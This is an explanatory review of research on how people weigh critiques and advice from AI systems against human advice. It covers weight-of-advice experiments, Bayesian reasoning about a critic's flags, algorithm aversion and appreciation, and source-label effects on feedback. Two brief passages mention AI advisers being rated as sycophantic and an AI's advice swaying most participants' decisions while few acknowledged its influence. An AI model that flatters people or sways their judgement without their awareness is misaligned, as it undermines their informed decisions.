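# How people discount or overweight critiques that come from an AI

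## What it means to give a critique too little or too much weight

An AI critic is a system that reads a finished piece of work, such as an answer, a review or computer code, and explains its flaws to a person in writing. Such critiques now go to programmers, peer reviewers and labelers, the people who rate or correct the outputs of AI models so that developers can train and evaluate those models. Each must decide how much a critique should change a judgment they have already made. Psychologists studied that decision with human advisors long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

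Suppose a labeler is grading a model's answer to a school problem. A shop raises the price of a $100 coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now? The model's answer has three steps: the coat starts at $100, the increase raises the price to $120, and the cut takes off $20, bringing it back to $100. The labeler thinks this makes sense and marks it correct. An AI critic then comments that step 3 is wrong because 20% of $120 is $24, so the coat costs $96.

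The critic is right, so a labeler who dismisses the comment gives it too little weight. If the critic had instead objected to step 2 by wrongly claiming that a 20% rise on $100 comes to $125, a labeler who struck out that step would have given the critique too much weight. Discounting is giving a critique less weight than its reliability and evidence warrant, and overweighting is giving it more. Both definitions assume a standard for how much weight a critique deserves, which is harder to state than the definitions themselves.

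A critique is a claim that something already produced has a particular fault. If the critic had written only "$96", the labeler would have had a rival estimate and would have had to work out alone which answer was wrong and where. A grade of 4 out of 10 rates the work as a whole without locating a fault, and praise gives the labeler nothing to revise. These differences matter when reading the research because the classic experiments on advice used rival estimates. They also matter because a critique can be right when the critic's own answer is wrong. A critic that flagged step 3 and then miscalculated the price as $94 would still have found the fault.

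### Reasons and testimony

The comment on the coat problem asserts that step 3 is wrong and gives a reason. The assertion alone is testimony, so its worth depends on the source and how often that source has been right before. The reason is arithmetic that the labeler can check, and the result will be the same whether a language model or a professor wrote the comment.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, draws the contrast with four speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, flatly asserts something surprising about rocks, and a listener called Arthur thinks it 90% likely. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, makes an equally surprising assertion, and Arthur gives it 10%. With nothing else to go on, Arthur does well to consider who is speaking. David and Ernie, though, give their arguments. David's is detailed and comes with references, Ernie's takes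 several leaps of faith, and Arthur can now judge the arguments themselves. Someone who knows the arguments in full has "very little left to learn from authority". In the notation of probability:

P(error | reasons, source) = P(error | reasons)

Adding the source to what the labeler already knows leaves the probability where it was.

A geologist's opinion about rocks tracks the truth because it is based on good evidence and arguments, so someone who already has the arguments learns little more from the opinion. One reader of *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that slightly rearranging the words would yield the opposite lesson, that authority screens off evidence. But knowing an expert's opinion doesn't make the reasons for it redundant, because eminent people sometimes hold opinions for bad reasons, which only examining those reasons would reveal.

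So a labeler who has done the multiplication, and then forgets that a machine wrote the comment, has made no mistake. But it is hard to check reasons *fully*. If a critic objects that a cited court case held the opposite, a labeler who does not look up the case is still taking the critic's word for it, even if the comment reads like an argument. A critic can also leave out a fact that would rescue the step it attacks, and its track record helps indicate how hard to look for such a fact.

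How much of a critique a person can check varies with the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that answers yes or no on whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. With only that answer, the person must trust it blindly, disregard it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the AI's explanation allowed this kind of verification. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the AI's answer and confidence score produced the same benefit without an explanation. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves and five is a small number. Even when a person can check the AI's reasoning, finding a flaw in it doesn't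 settle the question. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the maze may still have another path that works. Similarly, a labeler who refutes a critique has ruled out only that objection, and the answer may still contain an error that nobody has mentioned.

Researchers can sometimes design a study that separates the checkable part of a critique from the rest. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind whose output they could show to labelers in pieces. Labelers could read and judge the search results and verbatim quotations from web pages. The assistant's verdict ("accurate" or "inaccurate") and its confidence score were testimony. Its written reasoning fell between the two, since it both summarized and interpreted the evidence.

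### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A person, the judge, makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate, and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, put fifteen questions about historical dates to 30 students. One asked in what year the Suez Canal first opened. In his sample screen the student has first guessed 1905, and "advisor K" has guessed 1830. The student's response then yields a number:

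weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who moves from 1905 to 1880 after receiving advice of 1830 has covered 25 of the 75 years between the two guesses, so the weight is (1880 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.33. The weight is 0 if the student ignores the advice and 1 if the student adopts it outright. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given the correct year.

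Yaniv's students had good reason to take the advice seriously. It came from other students whose guesses were off by about 50 years on average, compared with 56 for their own, and accurate final answers earned a bonus. When two guesses are about equally good and their errors are independent, a sound rule is to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The students gave it a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 fell below 0.5. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the weight that would have served each student best on each question, and those weights averaged 0.44.

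The mean does not show that individual responses clustered toward the two ends of the scale. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of them, 0.7 or more in 22%, and in between in only 20%. Many responses were close to a plain yes or no, even where the scale allowed any compromise.

This lean towards one's own first estimate is called egocentric discounting, after Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They found it in three studies, and also found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Yaniv reports that participants noticed whether advice was good or poor, but discounted both. Later work has repeatedly confirmed the general pattern. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards an advisor's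 view when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Even advisors who seemed excellent therefore got slightly less weight than people's own estimates. Bailey and colleagues point out that descriptions can also mislead, so that people waste accurate advice from an unimpressive source or are harmed by poor advice from an impressive one.

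Yaniv argues that people favour their own estimates because they can recall the evidence behind them but don't have access to the evidence behind the advisor's. The better-informed half of his students, who presumably had more evidence to recall, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. If he is right, people may discount a critique less than a bare number, because a critique can include its reasons. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the recipient reading those reasons.

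It is debatable whether egocentric discounting is an error. A thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, grants that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that they bring to the laboratory a caution that serves them well outside it, where trusting too readily can do serious harm. Yaniv's figures suggest that this caution made little difference to accuracy, at least for dates. The advice students did take cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to every weight, the whole gap between 0.27 and 0.44, would have improved accuracy by only a further 3 to 6%, which the study could not distinguish from chance. But a labeler who is partly persuaded by a critique and still marks the coat problem "correct" gains no accuracy from it.

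Experiments on AI advice have to account for egocentric discounting. People move only about 30% of the way towards another person's estimate, so someone who moves that far towards an AI's estimate isn't necessarily showing algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ask whether individuals trust algorithms too little or merely trust themselves too much. To separate these, an experiment must give two groups identical advice and tell one that it came from a person and the other that it came from an algorithm.

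The weight-of-advice formula needs a number for the advice, and many critiques don't include one. If the critic writes only "step 3 is wrong", there is nothing to put in the denominator. A researcher can code "correct" as 0 and "incorrect" as 1, but then every weight is 0 or 1, and the average is the share of cases in which people switched. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) review both measures in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and find that neither suits free text well, since an AI's comment may be partly right and people may accept one part of it but not another. They ask whether someone who accepts a model's argument but declines its recommendation has relied on the model, which the older measures can't determine. The same problem arises when a labeler agrees that step 3 contains a fault but thinks the critic's correction is also wrong.

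Researchers who study critiques often measure uptake, the share of critiques after which the recipient changes the work. Uptake is easy to observe, but it counts changes for the worse the same as changes for the better. Researchers can also ask the labeler, before and after the critique, to estimate the probability that the answer contains an error, on a scale from 0 to 1. They can then compare the change in that estimate with the change the critique justified.

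### How much a flag should count

Before the labeler has looked at any reasons, a flag from a critic is pure testimony, and three quantities determine its value. Let *e* be the share of answers that contain an error. Let *h* be the critic's hit rate, the share of real errors that it flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flagged answer really is in error:

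P(error | flag) = *e*·*h* / (*e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*)

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers, with an error rate *e* of 0.2, a hit rate *h* of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.1. It flags 160 of the 200 answers with errors and 80 of the 800 correct ones. Of the 240 flags, 160 are right, so a flagged answer has a 67% chance of containing an error. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.3, the critic still catches 160 errors but also flags 240 correct answers, and the chance that a flag is right drops to 40%. Because correct answers outnumber faulty ones four to one, a modest rise in the false-alarm rate makes flags much less reliable.

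The lack of a flag is also evidence about an answer. With *f* = 0.1, the critic leaves 760 answers unflagged, and 40 of these, or about 5%, contain errors it missed, compared with an error rate of 20% before the critic looked. A labeler should therefore be considerably more confident in an unflagged answer, but should still check it when a missed error would have serious consequences.

A critic can be worth heeding even if its flags are wrong more often than right. When *f* = 0.3, a flag doubles the chance of an error from 20% to 40%. A labeler who still puts the chance at 20% is discounting the flag, and one who becomes nearly certain of an error is overweighting it. What the labeler should do at 40% depends on how long a second look takes and how much harm a wrong mark would cause. If the critique gives a reason as easy to check as 20% of $120, it makes sense to check it and rely on the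 result instead of the 40% estimate.

The formula can also justify a labeler's preference for their own judgment. The relevant *e* is the share of errors among the answers that this labeler has passed as correct. A careful labeler might let through only 5% with errors. If the critic's rates on those answers are still 0.8 and 0.1, a flagged answer has a 30% chance of containing an error instead of 67%. An expert who overrules most such flags may be reasonable, while a novice who does the same would lose good corrections. This depends on experts knowing that they are experts, and a critic's hit rate may well differ on the subtle errors they miss.

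In practice, labelers seldom know *h* and *f*. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two problems that can result. A person may be wrong about how accurate the AI is in general, and information about its past accuracy might correct this. Or the person may be right about its general accuracy but misjudge the case at hand, perhaps because they lack the motivation to study it. Better incentives, or an interface that makes people pause to think, might then help more.

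### Over-reliance, under-reliance and telling critiques apart

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a person can have one without the other. In a review of earlier work, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people sometimes accept an AI's advice despite their reservations about the system, and that agreeing with the AI's conclusion can make them examine its reasoning less closely. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how a labeler will treat the next critique.

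People over-rely on an AI when seeing its wrong output makes them do worse than they would have done alone. They under-rely on it when they stay wrong even though its output was right. Jain and colleagues use essentially these definitions. On the items their assistant got wrong, they compare the errors of assisted labelers with those of labelers who worked alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) apply a stricter test to the individual case. They record each person's answer before the advice arrives and count over-reliance only when someone who was right switches to a wrong answer. Without that first answer, a researcher can't distinguish someone the AI misled from someone who would have made the same mistake anyway.

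A single case of over-reliance does not prove that a person gives critiques too much weight. If a labeler accepts a flag that has a 67% chance of being right, on an answer too technical to check, they have weighed it sensibly but will still be wrong about one time in three. Fok and Weld draw a similar distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by how the decision to rely on the AI turned out, and strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the decision was a good policy given what the person knew.

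The average acceptance rate hides a more basic difference. Suppose two labelers each accept exactly half of the 240 flags from the example above, of which 160 are right and 80 are wrong.

| | Critiques accepted (of 240) | Right critiques accepted (of 160) | Wrong critiques accepted (of 80) | Flagged answers finally judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler A | 120 (50%) | 80 (50%) | 40 (50%) | 120 (50%) |
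| Labeler B | 120 (50%) | 112 (70%) | 8 (10%) | 184 (77%) |

The two labelers follow the critic equally often. Labeler A might as well be choosing at random, and would do better by accepting every flag, which gives 160 correct judgments. Labeler B does better than that policy, and so adds something the critic lacks. Researchers increasingly reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for what B has. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, adopts a definition that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

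Guo and colleagues quantify this distinction. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, which is 0.5 for both labelers. If careful checking could settle every flag, the ideal labeler would accept the 160 right ones, a level of 0.67, so by this definition A and B both *under*-rely. A labeler who accepts only 120 critiques can judge at most 200 of the 240 answers correctly, and only if all 120 critiques are right. Both labelers therefore lose 40 answers by accepting too few critiques. They lose the rest, 80 answers for A and 16 for B, by accepting wrong critiques in place of right ones, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Urging A to trust the critic more would recover some of the 40 but would not help A tell a good critique from a bad one.

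Real people can come close to labeler A. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. They chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. Among people who saw the advice without an explanation, those who had started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer in 29.6% of cases, and those who had started out right switched to its wrong answer in 28.1%. The similar rates suggest that people weren't recognizing wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% of wrong advice that people resisted as a sign that they could. People who keep their own answer about 70% of the time whatever the advice is will also resist about 70% of the wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, the gap between the two rates widened, to 38.9% and 30.6%,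 although the evidence for the rise in accepting right advice was borderline.

A score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If advice is right more often than wrong and the score counts every good outcome equally, it will rise when people accept more of all advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance was not detectably different for right and wrong advice.

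## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings seem to conflict on whether people take advice from algorithms. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer or trust a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm.

Researchers tested aversion and appreciation in different ways. To study aversion, they let people watch an algorithm make forecasting errors, then asked whether they would bet on the algorithm or on a human. To study appreciation, they gave people advice from a source with no track record, varied only whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or a person, and measured how far people moved their own estimates toward it. The same person can show both effects, trusting an unfamiliar algorithm's estimate more than a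 stranger's and then abandoning the algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Neither effect shows whether people gave the advice the right amount of weight, since someone can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little.

In most of this research, an "algorithm" is a formula that produces only a number, with no objections or reasons, so applying the results to AI critics takes some care.

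### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the first finding its name. It reports five studies with about 2,400 people. In three, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read a real past applicant's details, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted that student's percentile among classmates on a measure of success. In the other two, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. For each task, the researchers built a statistical model from the same kinds of information and told participants about it.

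Four of the studies randomly split people into four groups. One group made practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's forecasts beside the true answers, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. In the first study, people made a single choice between their own forecasts and the model's for all ten forecasts, and earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

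The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. Human errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about business students and 90 to 97% larger in forecasts of airline ranks. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. Yet in all four studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts. The model did better for 83% of them, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only people who had seen the model do better, the drop remained clear in three of the four studies but could have been due to chance in the smaller airline study.

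They attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human, themselves included, after seeing the same mistake. The ratings in the first study fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, people without practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in their own forecasts at 2.70. People who had seen both perform rated them 2.63 and 2.66, so confidence in the model was lower in this group while confidence in their own forecasts was almost the same. Confidence doesn't explain everything, because most people who rated the two equally still bet on the human.

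Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger airline study, people without practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was closer but still far too high. Yet they made worse choices than people without practice, because the alternative to the model was a forecaster with roughly twice its error.

### The same advice under two labels

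Logg and colleagues studied how people use advice from algorithms whose past performance they have not seen. They used the judge-advisor procedure to measure the weight of advice. In the first three experiments, every participant in a task received the same numbers as advice. These were averages of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute them to either people or a simple algorithm. Later experiments varied the descriptions of the source.

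| Task | Participants | Weight under a human label | Weight under an algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the weight again, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
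| Make a visual estimate, knowing how many people's guesses lay behind the advice | 671 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

People gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm each time, even when they were judging romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues showed the dating materials to 119 academics, many of them recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the academics predicted that advice labeled as *human* would get 0.14 more weight. When another 52 people in the fourth experiment could choose their adviser, 75% picked the algorithm over the other participant.

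The last row of the table shows that people can favor an algorithm's advice over a person's and still discount it. Participants knew that the human advice was one person's guess and that the algorithm drew on the guesses of 314 people. The best weight for a single peer's guess is about 0.5, and participants gave it 0.24, which is too low by about 0.26. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 0.34, but the best weight for an average of 314 guesses is nearly 1, so they underweighted it by more, about 0.66.

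Logg and colleagues also found two limits to the effect, and both bear directly on critiques.

People choose an algorithm less often when the alternative is their own judgment than when it is another person's. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task and had them choose, with no practice, whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), and the gap arose because people rated their own estimates above a stranger's (2.86 against 2.53). Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar pattern across their studies, where participants bet on the model more readily against someone else than against themselves, but the researchers caution against comparing separate experiments.

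A critique always puts a person in the second situation, because it disputes something they have written or a judgment they have already made. The 66% is therefore a better guide than the 88%, though it may be too high. These participants had not yet made an estimate when they chose, so they had less to defend than a peer reviewer reading an objection to a finished review.

The second limit is expertise. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals who worked in US national security with 301 people from an online labor pool. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the probabilities of three events, which concerned Tesla's electric car deliveries, government sanctions over a cyberattack, and the formal start of Britain's exit from the European Union. The online group relied more on advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals relied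 little on advice under either label. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the professionals did worse than the online group with algorithmic advice.

The professionals' loss is real, but it rests on three forecasts, and the quality of the advice varied. The advised chance of cyber sanctions was 12%, and the sanctions came on December 29, so people who ignored that advice did better. The professionals also differed from the other group in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 were men and they were seven years older on average. The low weight they gave the advice is a firmer result, at less than the roughly 30% that people usually give.

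AI critics are often meant for experts, such as programmers and scientific reviewers, so a general reluctance to take advice could lead them to ignore much of what a good critic finds. But experts may respond differently to criticism than to other advice. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports on investment experts who evaluated possible investments with AI advice. Advice against investing significantly changed their evaluations, while advice to invest did not. The experts believed that an AI could apply explicit criteria well but doubted its grasp of tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Failing an explicit criterion was enough to reject an investment, but recommending one seemed to require tacit knowledge too. The experts did not show this asymmetry when the advice came from humans.

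A critique is like the advice against investing in that one demonstrable fault can be enough to justify it. If people hold the same belief in other settings, a programmer would accept an AI's claim about an unhandled error more readily than its opinion that a design is clumsy. But nobody in the investment study was defending their own work, so the comparison covers only part of a critic's task.

### Does seeing errors turn people away?

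Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* examined 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions by patients, who have strong reasons to care about the result. Patients used the algorithm somewhat less after it made a mistake, but they increased their use of it by a larger amount after making a mistake themselves. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people abandon algorithms because they forgive machines less readily than themselves.

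Lin then ran a controlled laboratory experiment. The asymmetry favored humans in one-shot decisions, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found, but it favored algorithms in repeated decisions, as in the insulin data. Lin concludes that feedback about performance is not the fundamental cause of aversion and may even increase the use of algorithms over time.

This is consistent with the design of the earlier experiment, in which participants who bet on the model handed over ten forecasts at once and could not change their minds. People who decide repeatedly, such as a patient choosing again at each dose, have many chances to notice their own errors and try the alternative.

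A labeler working through several hundred critiques also makes repeated decisions, but usually lacks the feedback the patient gets from blood sugar, which rises or falls within hours. Labelers who reject a critique may never learn whether it was right, so they may not see their own mistakes, which could push them towards relying on the critic. But they can spot an obviously foolish critique at once. If they see the critic's errors and not their own, they could gradually become averse to it even in repeated work. This is a guess, untested by either the insulin data or the forecasting studies.

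Poor feedback can also mislead people. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional, with real money at stake. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often. This tendency was weaker when they saw how the investments were doing along the way, because the outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. A sound investment can lose money for a while, so interim results are an unreliable way to judge an adviser.

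### Judging a finished answer

Forecasting experiments test whether people rely on an algorithm for an outcome that nobody knows yet, while labelers judge whether a finished piece of text is right. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) tested a task much closer to labeling. In the experiment, 349 people in Britain saw five multiple-choice questions about economics, each with a selected answer, and earned £0.50 for every answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Some participants read that economists had supplied the answers, some that AI chatbots had, and some read nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same answers, of which three were right and two were wrong.

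Antoniou's model distinguishes two reasons for marking down an algorithm's answer. A person may believe that algorithms are less able, or may dislike approving an algorithm's work even when it is just as good. In simplified notation:

aversion = *w* · (*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>A</sub>) + (*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>H</sub>)

Here *μ*<sub>H</sub> and *μ*<sub>A</sub> are the abilities the person expects of humans and algorithms, and *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>A</sub> measure the person's distaste for approving the work of each. The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the judgment that rests on those expectations rather than on the answer itself. As an answer becomes easier to check, *w* and the first term shrink towards 0, but the second term does not change. In the coat problem, a labeler who doubts that AI can do arithmetic should stop doubting the critique after working out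 20% of $120, while one who hates being corrected by a machine will still resist it.

To vary *w*, Antoniou gave half the participants questions with clear mathematical answers and the other half policy questions, which call for more judgment. Each participant's score was the number of answers they marked correct minus the number they marked incorrect, ranging from −5 to 5. If beliefs about ability caused aversion, the economists' label should have helped more on the policy questions. With that label, scores were 0.26 higher on the policy questions and 0.12 lower on the mathematical ones, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

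By Antoniou's own calculation, the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect on the policy questions. A formal test found the two labels equivalent on the mathematical questions, but it allowed a gap of up to 1.5 points, and changing one verdict moves the score by only 2. The attempt to vary *w* may also have failed, because participants judged about 1.2 more answers correctly on the policy questions, which were supposed to be the uncertain ones, than on the mathematical ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about which term of the equation matters. They do count against a large general bias towards answers from humans, or at least from economists, whom participants may not have trusted very much.

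Antoniou suggests that algorithm aversion may arise more in delegation, where people hand over a decision and may regret it, than in evaluation. This would help reconcile the null result with the forecasting studies. It would also suggest that AI critiques meet less aversion, since a labeler who reads a critique still makes the decision.

### What people say and what they do

Several experiments have compared what people think of an adviser with what they do with its advice.

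*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a poster with Andreas Kappes of City, University of London, describes two experiments that measured whether people preferred an AI or a human adviser and how much weight they gave the advice. In total, 716 people played an investment game for real stakes, over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round they chose an amount to invest, received advice labeled as AI or human, and chose again. The average preference in the first experiment was 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (strong preference for a human). The average weight of advice was 0.43 and did not differ between the two sources. The second experiment replicated these results.

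People who strongly preferred one kind of adviser did take more of its advice, but their stated intention to take the advice predicted their behavior better. Musso's explanation is that people compare two advisers when they state a preference, but not when they take advice. Someone who would rather hear from a human still has to decide what to do with the AI's figure when no human adviser's figure is shown.

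In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, participants followed ChatGPT's advice more than the financial professional's and were more satisfied with it. But when participants in one of the experiments could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. People seem to have been unsure what an AI could do until they saw its recommendations. The recommendations came from different sources, so their content, rather than the label, may explain some of the difference in how much participants followed them.

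High ratings of an AI adviser don't guarantee that its advice will have more influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had people decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without any advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also as more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter or agree. The chat logs partly support the favorable ratings, since the AI advisers offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. But donations did not differ across the three conditions. The advice may have moved individual donations in opposite directions without changing the average, and there was no correct donation for good arguments to reveal.

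People can also overweight advice from an AI. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports on an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. 86% of participants followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. The 86% figure alone doesn't show how much the advice changed people's decisions, because some participants might have made the same choice without it. The lack of acknowledgment is still a problem for detecting overweighting by asking people whether an AI influenced them.

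### From forecasts to critiques

Dietvorst and colleagues' result applies most directly to the decision whether to use a critic. A programmer who turns off an AI reviewer after a week of false alarms has made the same kind of choice as their participants, and may also be giving up something better than the alternative. The result is a weaker guide to how the programmer treats any single critique, because the programmer can accept, reject or partly use each one. A later paper on the same forecasting problem, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that they forecast better as a result. This held even when the experimenters severely restricted the changes, which left participants with much less control than a reader has over a critique.

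The advice experiments don't establish how large the label effect is for written critiques. Logg and colleagues' participants received a number with no reasoning, so the word "algorithm" was nearly all they had to go on. A written critique gives people something to inspect, so by Antoniou's equation their beliefs about the source should count for less. But a critique that tells people their own work is wrong may also provoke feelings that guessing a stranger's weight does not, and those feelings could make the label matter more. The advice experiments can't show which of these two differences has the stronger effect.

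The advice in these experiments was also mostly good. In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so moving towards the advice improved the estimate. In every forecasting study, the model beat the human on average. Greater reliance therefore usually improved accuracy, which need not hold for a critic that also flags correct answers. Antoniou mixed right answers with wrong ones, but the main score counts how many answers people approved, whether they were right or wrong.

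## The same feedback under a human or an AI label

Researchers test whether the label matters for written feedback, as it did for numerical advice, by again keeping the content the same and changing only the named author. Any difference in how people respond is a source effect.

Many researchers have given one class comments from a teacher and another class comments from an AI, which is easier than varying only the label. Kaliisa and colleagues pooled 41 comparisons of AI and human feedback and found no significant overall difference in how much students learned. But Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, point out that the content in these studies varied along with the source. Similar results could mean that the label makes no difference, or that one source gave better feedback but students took it less seriously.

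*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) cites a Java course in which students improved their assignments more after an instructor's feedback than after feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4. The students did not know which feedback they had received, so the difference probably came from the comments themselves. AI feedback also tends to arrive within seconds, while a teacher's may take days, and the wait could change how students work.

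### Two opposite effects in a call center

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) analyzed data from a field experiment at a financial company in Asia whose call center phones people with overdue loans. For a month, 265 recently hired employees received a daily email about mistakes in their calls. Each email quoted the faulty passages, such as a vague statement or an insult to the customer, and suggested better wording.

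An AI system wrote the emails for about half the employees, and experienced managers wrote them for the rest. The company separately randomized whether the email named the AI system or a manager as its author. This produced four groups, and in two of them, with about half the employees, the email named the wrong author.

| Actual author | Named author | Employees | Average collected per day (local currency) | Mistakes corrected |
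|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 64 | 11,212 | 14.1 |
| AI | Manager | 69 | 11,882 | 18.4 |
| Manager | AI | 66 | 9,994 | 5.3 |
| Manager | Manager | 66 | 10,489 | 6.3 |

Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received the managers'. Employees who *believed* their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed a manager had written it. If the company had labeled every email truthfully, it would have seen a 6.9% gain from using AI, but could not have told from that figure that the label had reduced the gain.

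The last column of the table counts mistakes that the emails flagged in the first week but not in the fourth, which is a fair way to compare labels. It is less suited to comparing the AI with the managers, because the AI flagged about 24 mistakes per email and the managers about 11, so the AI's readers had more to correct. Among employees whose feedback came from the AI, those who knew this corrected 23% fewer mistakes than those who thought it came from a manager. In a pilot, the AI had wrongly identified mistakes less than 1% of the time, so employees who ignored more of its critiques because of the label were discounting them.

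In a survey after the experiment, employees who saw the AI label trusted the quality of the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Only the distrust concerns how good the critiques were. An employee could accept that the AI was right about a phone call and still resent being corrected by a possible replacement. Tong and colleagues found that both attitudes were associated with fewer corrections and lower collections. Because they had not randomized the attitudes, they treat this as suggestive evidence that the attitudes explain the label's effect.

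The label did the most harm among employees who had been at the company for three months or less. Among those with four months or more, its effect was indistinguishable from zero. Tong and colleagues suggest that longer-serving employees feel more secure because they have more support within the firm. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, and the average age was 20, so the result may not apply to employees with decades of experience.

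### When people doubt the human label

The call center's best results came from employees who wrongly believed that a manager had written the AI's feedback. People may have been easier to deceive this way before chatbots were common.

Morris and Maes gave 148 adults an online tutorial in creative coding, where beginners write short programs that draw pictures. At four points, each person submitted code and received comments on the programming and the design. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the comments from the same template, mixing encouragement with specific corrections, such as that a triangle would not appear because all its corners were at the same point. The experiment held constant how the feedback was produced, but the wording varied with each person's program.

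Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups:

- 49 received feedback labeled as AI after 5 seconds.
- 49 received feedback labeled as AI after 60 seconds.
- 50 received feedback after 60 seconds that was said to come from a human teaching assistant.

Comparing the two groups with AI labels isolates the effect of the delay. People who waited 60 seconds wrote more complex programs than people who waited 5 seconds, by 0.55 standard deviations, without working longer. Morris and Maes suggest that the pause gave them time to reflect. Researchers comparing instant AI feedback with slower human feedback could easily have attributed this benefit to the human.

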